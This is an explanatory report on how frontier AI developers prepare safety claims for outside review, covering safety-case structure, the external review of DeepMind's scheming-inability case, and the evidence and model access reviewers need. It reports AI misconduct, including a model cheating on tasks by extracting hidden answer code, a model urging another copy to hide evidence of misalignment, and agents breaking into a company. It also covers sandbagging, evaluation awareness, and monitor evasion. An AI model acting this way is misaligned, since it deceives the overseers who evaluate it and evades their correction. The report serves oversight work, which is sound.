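# Preparing AI safety claims for external review and disclosing known residual risks

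## What external review of AI safety claims is

External review of AI safety claims means having people outside an AI company check its reasons for believing that its systems are safe enough to use. It mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. The companies that build these models also run most of the safety tests on them and decide when to release them.

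In 2025, for example, Anthropic argued that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, carried a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model acts on its own, against its developer's wishes, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument covered both Anthropic's internal use of the models and use by customers, and it extended to future models within a stated scope. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed drafts of the argument and agreed with its conclusion.

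An outsider would need more than a copy of the model to check a safety claim from Anthropic. A week of good behaviour in test conversations is equally consistent with a harmless model and with one that recognises tests and behaves well during them. The outsider would want to know how Anthropic ran its own tests, what the raw results were, and whether anyone inside the company had doubts. Outsiders cannot observe some facts at all, such as how Anthropic trained the model. The materials that METR received included an unredacted internal review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the internal evidence behind Anthropic's ruling that Opus 4 stayed below an autonomy threshold in the company's own policy. METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions for the developer to confirm or deny in writing. It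 covered the assumptions that METR expected would change the conclusion if they turned out to be false. METR could not publish the answers at the time, so the public had to trust METR on those points instead of Anthropic.

### The documents under review

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a named risk from a named system, in a stated use, is below a stated level. Anthropic's statement about sabotage is an example. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of frontier developers, gives a blunter one: "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development".

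A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power also write them. In November 2026, Apollo Research, an evaluator specialising in deceptive behaviour by models, agreed to assess four claims at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developer, strong tests do not provoke subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. Together, the claims outline a safety case, and they depend on each other. If the reasoning behind an attempt would go undetected, a clean record of internal use is much weaker evidence, because an attempt might have gone unnoticed.

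In a risk report, a developer assesses the risks of its models without necessarily claiming that they meet a fixed safety threshold. Anthropic's February 2026 report, for example, includes a section on the danger of AI automating research and development. A system card is the public document in which a developer reports a model's tests, safeguards and limitations, as Anthropic did for Claude 4. System cards often include results from outside evaluators but can give few details of how the evaluators reached those results, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

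### Kinds of outside scrutiny

People use "evaluation", "assessment", "review" and "audit" loosely, which can give a developer undeserved credit. It helps to sort the work by the question the outsider is trying to answer.

| Kind of scrutiny | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External review | Do the developer's own argument and evidence support its conclusion? | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report |
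| Independent assessment | How large is the risk, on evidence that the outside body gathers for its own case? | METR's risk assessment exercises of 2026 |
| Model testing | What does this model do under these conditions? | SecureBio's tests of a model's biological capabilities |
| Compliance audit | Does the company meet a particular rule or standard? | Certification against the information-security standard ISO 27001 |

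METR separates reviewing a developer's case from building its own. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's work under separate headings for risk assessment exercises, reviews of developers' risk assessments, and evaluation reports.

A reviewer can accept a safety claim even when the developer's evidence is not enough to support it. In its May review of the research-automation section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) wrote that on Anthropic's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed that the catastrophic risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion anyway. By then METR had run its own evaluations of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and there were no public reports of the model automating any key domain of research. The review therefore gave more reassurance about the risk from Opus 4.6 than about whether to rely on Anthropic's reasoning next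 time.

Reading a developer's case and testing its product also catch different faults. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that a review of methods cannot find implementation errors that only show up when the tests run. Testing can also find faults that nobody had thought to put in a document. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker. They then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent itself. The resulting attack worked about half the time and would have let an attacker control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session.

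Sometimes outsiders cannot practically run the test themselves. Before OpenAI released the weights of its gpt-oss models for anyone to download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could retrain them into something dangerous. Finding out required large-scale training experiments, which few organisations outside the major laboratories have the equipment to run. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company therefore ran the experiments itself and asked outsiders to criticise its methods and results. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

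Even when outsiders can test the finished model, the results don't settle whether a company's safety claims are true. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Many also depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. For these reasons, Apollo wants evaluators to work inside the company. Apollo hopes to do that work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its point about timing is hard to dispute.

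The Frontier Model Forum adds a function it calls supplementation, in which a developer brings in outsiders because it lacks the expertise or staff for a test. The Forum says this work is less about evaluating safety claims than about designing specialist tests or adding capacity. A developer could therefore truthfully report that third parties took part in its safety work even if no outsider had examined its conclusion.

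The most ambitious proposal combines several of these activities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, plus evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, both with deep access to non-public information. The paper uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. It stated in January 2026 that no full audit of this kind yet existed, though it counted METR's sabotage review among the first at the lowest of its four levels of assurance. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to do this.

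### Who reviews, and who pays

Most specialist evaluators are small organisations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20, and guess that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR concentrates on what models can do autonomously and on loss of control. SecureBio covers biological risks. Transluce, another nonprofit, favours methods that examine a model's internals. The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI, its American counterpart, has substantially fewer resources. Academic teams also contribute. Princeton's HAL group was a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, which evaluators set up in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Commercial firms, including the consultancy Accenture, have begun to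 enter the field.

Governments fund their own institutes, while philanthropy and AI companies fund the other assessors. OpenAI says that it offers all its third-party assessors compensation, either as direct payment or as free use of its models, and that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors decline. METR, for example, takes no payment from AI companies, though it gets access to their products without paying for all the computing power it uses. Assessors that decline payment still depend on companies for future access. According to NPR, METR told readers of one report that its subsidized computing power and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with the companies.

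Letting companies pay their own reviewers has caused problems in other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million from advising it, and so had a strong incentive to keep Enron happy. A milder conflict of interest has already appeared in AI. When Anthropic brought in Accenture as an evaluator in September 2026, Accenture was also working with another part of Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and NPR noted that neither firm addressed the conflict in its press release. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could fund evaluators instead. Brundage and colleagues find the first two promising but don't recommend any of the three yet, because there is so little evidence on how well they work.

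### Why developers' own assessments are not enough

External review is useful even when a developer is honest. People who have spent months on a model are inclined to read ambiguous results in its favour, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Close-knit teams make this worse, since members keep doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. The company that judges whether a model is too risky to release also loses money and market position if it waits, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their tests or sign off early. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning against letting a manufacturer certify too much of its own work. OpenAI lists protection against "self-confirmation" among its reasons for inviting outsiders. Internal tests still matter, because the people who built a system know it far better than outsiders can. But British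 and American government testers have found safety problems that the developers' own staff had missed or left alone, and the developers then fixed them before release.

### The position in late 2026

Outside review became more politically important in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

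Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the agreement's four layers of oversight. Each company is to run technical and operational controls on its models, authorize an internal team to check that the controls work, engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to check them again, and appoint an independent board committee to receive the findings and see that the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no law or government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a giant loophole in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors. She runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair because Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR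 employee-level access in AI safety push* points out.

Both companies have since let outside reviewers in. Six METR employees had started work inside Anthropic by mid-October, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Several safety researchers complained that OpenAI's terms fell well short of its September promise, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Document reviews have also continued. METR published its verdicts on two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report in October and November.

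Better access alone will not fix the tests' weaknesses. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, told NPR that it is hard to know whether a result means anything outside the test's particular setting. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford, said, "It's a mess," and that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to systems of many interacting agents, because each step adds sources of variation. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate models when the models believe nobody is watching. None of NPR's interviewees concluded that testing was pointless. Mallen thought there was now fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, though that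 does not establish that they are safe.

Evaluators also work in a hurry. SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra model before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work, and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, blamed the rush on the companies, which in his view have all the bargaining power.

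A developer that wants a credible verdict from a small number of busy reviewers has to decide what to give them and whether to disclose the weaknesses it already knows about before anyone else finds them. It also needs to know how much time an omission would add to the review and how much it would weaken the verdict.

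## What makes a safety claim reviewable

Before a developer collects documents for a reviewer, it has to write down exactly what it is claiming. A reviewer could not show that "The model is safe for internal use" is wrong, because the statement doesn't specify which model, whose use, what harm or what period it covers. Engineers in older industries had the same problem. In the 1970s they began to require an explicit argument for why a design and its tests justified calling a system safe. In the 1990s they started to organise that argument around separate claims, an approach AI reviewers have since adopted.

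### Claims, arguments and evidence

In what engineers call the "claims, arguments, evidence" layout, a claim is a statement about the world that is either true or false. Evidence is an observation or a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence to a claim, or from several smaller claims (subclaims) to a larger one. Drawn as a diagram, the case looks like an upside-down tree, with the top-level claim at the root and the evidence at the tips of the branches.

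*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a stricter version of this layout, in which each step of reasoning is deductive wherever possible, meaning that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must also be true. This usually requires adding a side condition, which is an assumption the step needs in order to work. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that writing these assumptions down exposes any doubts about the reasoning.

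*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a developer claims that it could take a model offline within seven days of detecting a new type of cyberattack. The subclaims cover monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case and running an emergency shutdown. Even if all the subclaims are true, the seven-day claim holds only if the steps follow one another without delay. If the developer writes down this side condition, a reviewer can ask who would authorise the shutdown at a weekend.

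The evidence for the shutdown subclaim is a successful drill, with its own side condition that the drill resembled a real emergency. If a reviewer finds signs that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure, those signs are a defeater, a reason to doubt a step in the argument. Barrett, Fox and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a real shutdown that took twelve days. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence, for example that nobody timed the drill properly. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim, for example that the drill did take two days but everyone knew it was coming.

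Evidence can also agree with a claim and still be worthless. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a team that checked its method of marking tests against the previous version of a system. If the requirements have changed since then, the check gives no information about the changed parts. They therefore ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and compare that with how likely it would be if the claim were false. One measure they give is

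[P(e | c) − P(e | not c)] / [P(e | c) + P(e | not c)]

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true. To take invented numbers, suppose a harmless model would get through a two-week trial without incident 99% of the time, and a dangerous model that recognises trials would manage it 90% of the time. A clean trial then scores about 0.05, close to nothing. If the dangerous model would get through only 10% of the time, the same clean trial scores about 0.82. Bloomfield and Rushby don't generally recommend putting numbers on these judgements. Asking the question with "low", "medium" and "high" is often enough to expose a weak piece of evidence.

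Under Assurance 2.0, a case is complete when the developer has searched thoroughly for defeaters and no credible doubt remains that would change the decision. Some doubt will always remain, and Bloomfield and Rushby require the developer to examine it and make a conscious decision about it. To guard against confirmation bias, they also suggest having a separate team build a counter-case, an argument that the top-level claim is false.

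### Rewriting a vague assurance

Suppose a developer has tried out a coding agent with 20 engineers, who checked every change it made. It now wants to give the agent to all 300 engineers in its research division, on the grounds that "the model is safe for internal use". The table adds the details missing from that claim step by step, along with one objection that each addition makes possible.

| Part of the claim | What the developer now commits to | An objection a reviewer can raise |
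|---|---|---|
| Decision supported | Extending access from 20 engineers to 300 | The 20 checked every change; with 300 users there will be too many changes to check |
| Harm | One incident, caused by a fault that the agent plants deliberately, that kills someone or costs over $100 million | An accidental fault could cost as much |
| System version and boundary | Version 7.2 of the model, with its tools, memory and monitoring software | The tests used version 7.1 without the memory |
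| Deployment environment | The research division, with no route to live customer systems | Some of the engineers hold passwords that open those systems |
| Acceptance threshold | A chance of such an incident below 1 in 1,000 over the whole period | Two hundred clean test runs cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 |
| Period of validity | Six months, or until the next version if that comes sooner | The developer plans to give the agent internet access in the second month |
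| Findings that would overturn it | A confirmed attempt to switch off logging, or engineers approving more than 5% of planted faults in a drill | The monitoring software could not detect an attempt to switch off logging |

Reviewers could not have raised most of these objections against the original sentence. If one had pointed out that the tests used version 7.1, the developer would have replied that "the model" meant the whole product line.

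The rewritten claim covers much less. It excludes accidental faults, so the developer needs a separate argument about those before it extends access, and would mislead staff by continuing to tell them that the agent was "safe". Barrett, Fox and colleagues describe a related choice about how strong to make a claim. A developer can claim with little confidence that its system poses no cyber risk, or with much more confidence that the chance of losses above a stated sum is below a stated figure. The weaker claim is often more useful to the person making the decision, who can see how much risk is left.

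### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to a real safety case. Google DeepMind researchers had published this safety case about the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (May 2025). It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developer does not want.

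The paper contained an inability case: it argued that the model could not do the harm, whatever its goals. Anthropic had suggested in 2024 that this was probably the cleanest argument available for models of the time, since the developer does not have to establish what the model is trying to do. According to the reviewers, DeepMind's version went as follows:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human and basic situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of its own circumstances to make use of them.
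2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. So it could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. DeepMind supported the first premise by citing earlier research and comparing the model with a human employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. For the second premise, it relied on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

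Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Some had never worked on a safety case before. DeepMind clarified what the top-level claim meant before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. In between, the reviewers worked from published material. They read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before discussing them, then divided the work of checking the logic, weighing the evidence, tracing possible routes to harm and building counter-cases.

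Robin Bloomfield helped invent Assurance 2.0 and was one of the reviewers, so the reviewers' report that the method worked well is not neutral. They admit that many of their main concerns were already visible on the first, unstructured reading, at least once they had pooled their notes. A few early doubts were left out of the structured analysis, including that the safety case dealt with whether the model could scheme and not with how likely it was to try. With no comparison team, it is hard to tell how much the method added to what six careful readers would have found without it. Readers can check the gaps the reviewers found against the case itself, without relying on the method.

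### What was missing, and how the reviewers filled it in

DeepMind's paper did not define "severe harm". In separate work, the company had described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers could not test the claim without a threshold, so they set their own, based on New York's RAISE Act and a British government scale. They counted an incident as severe if it cost over $1 billion, killed more than 100 people or caused thousands of casualties.

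Vague thresholds are common in the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve developers. Every developer scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable criteria. The two studies share an author, so they are not fully independent, but Stelling and colleagues published the quotations behind their scores.

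The DeepMind paper also lacked a system model, a description of what the claim covered. "AI model X" might have meant the language model alone or the model with its tools, memory and monitoring. The reviewers wrote their own system model, with eleven components that included the people who assign work and those who can shut the system down. DeepMind's tests had mainly examined one of the eleven, the language model itself. This matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. For example, a model that cannot work out where it is running might find the answer in its instructions or in notes saved from an earlier session.

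The term "internal deployment" was also unclear. It could have meant use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Chrome. The two readings call for very different amounts of evidence, because a fault that spread through Android could reach billions of people. The reviewers assessed both and judged exposure to be substantial either way.

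The reviewers also had to map the routes to harm. DeepMind had described three, in which a model sabotages code, research or decisions, but only informally. The reviewers added routes that don't require scheming. In one, a safety researcher runs a test agent on an account with high-level privileges and leaves its internet access open. The agent collects passwords and sets itself up on an outside server. It needs neither stealth nor situational awareness to do this, so tests of those abilities provide little reassurance about this route.

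DeepMind expected its case to hold for immediate successors to the model within about four months. It did not tie that limit to anything measurable, even though it was improving abilities, such as planning, that also make a model better at stealth. Later evidence supports the worry about successors. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports a notable increase in scheming-related reasoning in Gemini 3 models compared with Gemini 2.5. This doesn't refute the 2025 case, because it is evidence of what the newer models tend to do, not of whether they could do it without being caught. It does show why the conclusion should be checked again before anyone applies it to a new generation.

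Finally, the reviewers published a list of 20 defeaters, or open doubts about the case, and DeepMind had already named ten of them. For instance, it had acknowledged that AI agents might act too fast for human overseers, that its human comparison data were sparse and noisy, and that the model might have deliberately underperformed on the tests (sandbagging). DeepMind still expected the case to hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how large any of these risks were or explain why it found them acceptable.

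### Two costly accidents

The reviewers looked for historical counter-examples to one of DeepMind's supporting claims, that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm", and gave most weight to two. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. The reviewers put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone, but the headline of the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn", which is an upper bound. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary controls without anyone being exceptionally cunning.

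Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so by their definition it was not severe harm. CrowdStrike is a much better example. But both incidents were accidents, and the people responsible had nothing to hide. A model trying to cause an outage would have to find a change that did enough damage and make it look innocent, which takes more skill than making a mistake. The accidents are therefore weaker evidence than the reviewers suggest against the narrower argument about scheming in the body of DeepMind's paper.

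These two incidents are stronger evidence against the top-level claim, which covered severe harm of any kind from a misaligned model. The reviewers understood that DeepMind had deliberately worded that claim broadly because it assumed oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The CrowdStrike incident shows that oversight of skilled professionals does not always prevent severe harm. The review mentions a third incident, at the French bank Société Générale, only in an appendix. The bank lost billions of euros in 2008 on trades that an employee had concealed. This incident deserved more attention because it involved deliberate deception.

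### Moderate and weak support

The reviewers of DeepMind's tests found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed. They found only weak support for the claim that it lacks stealth that would matter in real use. They rated the corresponding claims about situational awareness the same way.

The narrow claims are better supported because the results bear on them directly. If the model had been very good at these tasks, it would probably have passed more of them. One stealth test required the model to spot an opportunity for subversion, carry it out and remove the traces. Another required it to word forbidden content so that a monitor would miss it. Gemini's poor results on these two tests are real evidence for the claims. The other three tests provide much less. One measured whether models could sway people's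 decisions without being caught. They succeeded 35% to 56% of the time, which hardly counts in favour of safety, although the test is closer to one of persuasion than of stealth.

The broad claims require the further assumption that failing the tasks means failing in the workplace. The reviewers thought the model might have failed the tasks for other reasons, such as being bad at using its tools, sandbagging, or lacking help that the full system would provide. They also thought the eleven tests of situational awareness amounted to about three distinct tests, because in nine of them the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without editing a configuration file.

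The reviewers gave these verdicts in words rather than numbers because the evidence overlapped and numerical estimates would have been too subjective. The two people who weighed the evidence found that the exercise forced them to look at it from different angles, but that its outputs were "not directly useful". Redwood Research criticised a later report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model for the same weakness. It said the report relied on fairly weak experiments to show that the model could not evade monitoring, and suggested that arguments from this kind of inability may be the ones such reports depend on most.

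### What the reviewers want from developers

Much of what Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues ask for is in the table above: the decision, the version, the environment, the period of validity and the findings that would overturn the claim. They want the developer to set out the whole case as claims, arguments and evidence, so that reviewers do not have to reconstruct it from a research paper and a model card. They also ask for:

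- a statement of which parts of the argument are strongest and which are most uncertain
- a log of hazards with their causes and consequences, and a reason to believe that the log is complete
- a target for each risk, and a table matching each safety requirement to the test that supports it
- an analysis of routes to harm, including those that involve human error and no scheming
- a justification for how much rigour the developer applied, given how bad a failure could be
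- for every doubt still open, an estimate of the remaining risk and a reason for accepting it.

Reviewers would also need test records and, where possible, access to the system. Under the recommendations, developers should expect several rounds of challenge and reply. The company, rather than named employees, should sign the case, because the company makes the decision and criticism is easier to give and receive when it isn't aimed at a colleague.

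The reviewers think that with a closer working relationship, they could have sent the case back as soon as they spotted basic problems and asked for the missing analysis before doing any more work. That is plausible, but their list of documents comes from one review of one case. They do not estimate what it would cost a developer to produce all these documents, or show which of them would have changed their conclusions. The system description and the definition of harm most deserve priority, since the reviewers had to invent their own before they could start.

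### Did the review hold DeepMind to the wrong standard?

DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply. Its most obvious defence is that its researchers wrote a research paper and the reviewers judged it as a deployment decision. The reviewers concede that they could not tell which it was and say they applied the standard for deployment. DeepMind's policy documents mostly support the defence. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called the approach to misalignment exploratory, described the relevant capability levels as illustrations, and set no explicit criteria for accepting risk at those levels. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* still used the word "exploratory" in November 2025.

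On the other hand, the company cited the safety case in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public document that accompanied the model, so a reader could reasonably have taken the case as part of the reason to think the model was safe. The defence is also getting weaker, because tests that began as research now have a place in company policy. Google DeepMind (2025) added a new category, "tracked capability levels", to its framework on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review, and version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* lists one for stealth and situational awareness. The original paper could have settled the matter with one sentence stating what decision, if any, it supported.

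Standards from cars and aircraft may also not suit AI. An engineer can list the ways a braking system might fail because brakes have one job, but there is no such list for a general-purpose model. The reviewers note that safety work on systems that could cause severe harm typically aims for failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that nobody can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside. If no developer could meet the standard, failing it does not distinguish a careless developer from a careful one. The reviewers partly accept this by attributing the gaps to the state of the field. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out that frontier AI has no equivalent of ISO 26262 for car electronics or DO-178C for aircraft software, so developers have to decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

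Most of the gaps in the DeepMind case do not depend on that dispute, though. A developer can name the system, its users and the size of the harm without failure statistics. Waiting for AI to develop its standards as aviation did is also a poor plan. Stelling and colleagues observe that older industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, but a single AI accident could be irreversible.

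Developers may worry most about the demand that a completed case have no defeaters left, which is unattainable if taken literally. Barrett, Fox and colleagues considered a small fragment of a cyber safety case with seven independent parts, all of them necessary, and calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment would require 99.3% confidence in each part. With 95% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment would be about 70%, and a full safety case has far more than seven parts. These figures are rough at best, but they illustrate how quickly small doubts accumulate. Only one of 19 safety practitioners interviewed in an earlier study had a favourable view of calculating confidence this way.

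In Bloomfield and Rushby's original scheme, a doubt can stay in the case if the developer has examined it and knowingly accepted it. The review similarly calls for a risk assessment that the developer has made, communicated and accepted. On that reading, DeepMind named ten of its own defeaters but did not go on to assess and accept the risk they leave. For the noisy human comparison data, it could have shown how much the conclusion would change if the human scores were somewhat lower. Sandbagging is harder to assess, because a model that lacks an ability and a model that hides it can produce identical test results. The developer may have to record the size of that risk as unknown, in which case whoever approves the deployment is accepting an unmeasured risk and should sign a statement saying so.

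## The evidence and access reviewers need

Reviewers can rarely check even a precisely worded claim from a table of final scores. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model dug out hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400) if it left those attempts out. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. A reviewer who received only the 11.3-hour figure could not have known how much it depended on the way METR scored cheating.

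### What belongs in the package

Reviewers need to know how a developer designed its tests so they can judge whether those tests could have found the problem. In 2025, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Part of its evidence came from trials in which auditors looked for faults that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. The auditors did well, but METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) called this unsurprising because the faults were broad, common and easy to trigger. Success in these trials gave little reason to think that Anthropic would catch a rare or subtle fault.

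Reviewers also need the prompts and tools, since the same model can do much better or worse with different ones. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that fails to answer a dangerous question. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, or its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) may prohibit an answer. Reviewers can distinguish between these explanations if they have the system prompt.

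A related mistake is to stop testing before the model has shown its full ability. A record of elicitation, the developer's efforts to draw out that ability, helps a reviewer catch this. METR thought Opus 4 might manage many hour-long software tasks if an expensive setup generated perhaps a thousand answers to each and chose the most common. It did not think this made the model dangerous, partly because the setup would be impractical. Anthropic argued that its heavy training for reliability would have made it hard for the model to underperform on purpose. METR replied that Anthropic had not described the training. If it used mainly short tasks, the model could still have done so on long ones.

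Developers should explain how they set their thresholds. Anthropic rated how complex an act of sabotage would have to be on each of nine routes to harm, and argued that Opus 4's abilities fell short of those levels. METR could not tell how Anthropic had arrived at some of the ratings, mainly those for sabotaging safety research and for poisoning the training data of future models. METR classed this as a significant issue because an existing model might be capable of such sabotage if the company took no precautions. Human baselines, the scores of people who attempt the same tasks, can also mislead. If the developer recruited world-class specialists and gave them unlimited time, a model could score well below them and still be more capable than most criminals. The package should therefore include who the people were, how many took part, how much time they had, and which tools they could use.

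Reviewers need raw transcripts to see how a model arrived at a score. According to Charnock and colleagues, transcripts can reveal whether a poor result reflects a real limit or an inadequate test, and whether a model behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested. Apollo Research raised the concern that such recognition might explain the low rates of deception it found in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reviewers also need the failed and discarded runs so that they can detect selective reporting. A developer that repeats a test until it gets a reassuring score and publishes only that score misleads its readers, even if the score is accurate.

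Incident records help a reviewer notice when a company has reported no incidents only because nobody looked for them. METR advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, which would make statements about "not finding any concerning incidents" more convincing. The records depend on the company's logs. METR's *Updates* for October 2026 warn that AI systems could cover up their misbehaviour, and recommend protecting the tools that record it as critical security infrastructure.

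Even a full incident record can be hard to interpret. The incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such behaviour, because this suggested that OpenAI would detect worse behaviour too. But blatant misconduct is the easiest kind to catch, and METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Reviewers need to know how much of the model's activity the company monitored, and how, before they draw conclusions from the number of incidents.

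The most important facts about training concern the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. If a developer penalised a model for writing about deception there, the model may have stopped deceiving or may only have stopped writing about it. Monitors that read the text cannot distinguish these cases, so reviewers have to ask the developer whether it applied such penalties.

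Finally, the package should include evidence of internal dissent, because the published version of a safety argument rarely shows who disagreed with it. METR obtained an internal critique of Anthropic's report and asked whether any employee had made a whistleblowing complaint about the report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policy covered the report and that it had received no complaints of noncompliance related to sabotage. Brundage and colleagues would also give auditors meeting notes and decision logs, which may show doubts that nobody turned into a complaint.

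### Levels of access

Reviewers who want to run their own tests need access to the model as well as documents about it. With black-box access, they can only send it queries and read its responses. A developer can broaden this access by letting them see the raw chain of thought, switch off the safety filters, or test a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

Grey-box access also lets reviewers see some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and may let them retrain the model on their own data. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. A reviewer who asks 1,000 times has about a 10% chance of seeing it, but if a million users each asked the same question once, about 100 of them would see it. A reviewer who can see the word probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer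 directly.

White-box access lets reviewers read and alter all the model's internal activity and inspect its safety filters separately. It offers the best chance of finding a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model behave differently. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors would be very hard to find through queries alone, even if the reviewer had the full training data. Their evidence comes from models that anyone can download. In January 2026 they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed commercial model.

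To check whether employees follow the company's safety procedures, reviewers need documents and staff interviews. They also need time, which Charnock and colleagues treat as a separate dimension alongside model access and information. They combine the three into Access Levels:

- AL1 gives black-box access, basic information about training data and internal tests, fuller details of the safeguards, and at least 20 business days.
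- AL2 adds word probabilities, retraining and a detailed account of the developer's test methods, again with at least 20 business days.
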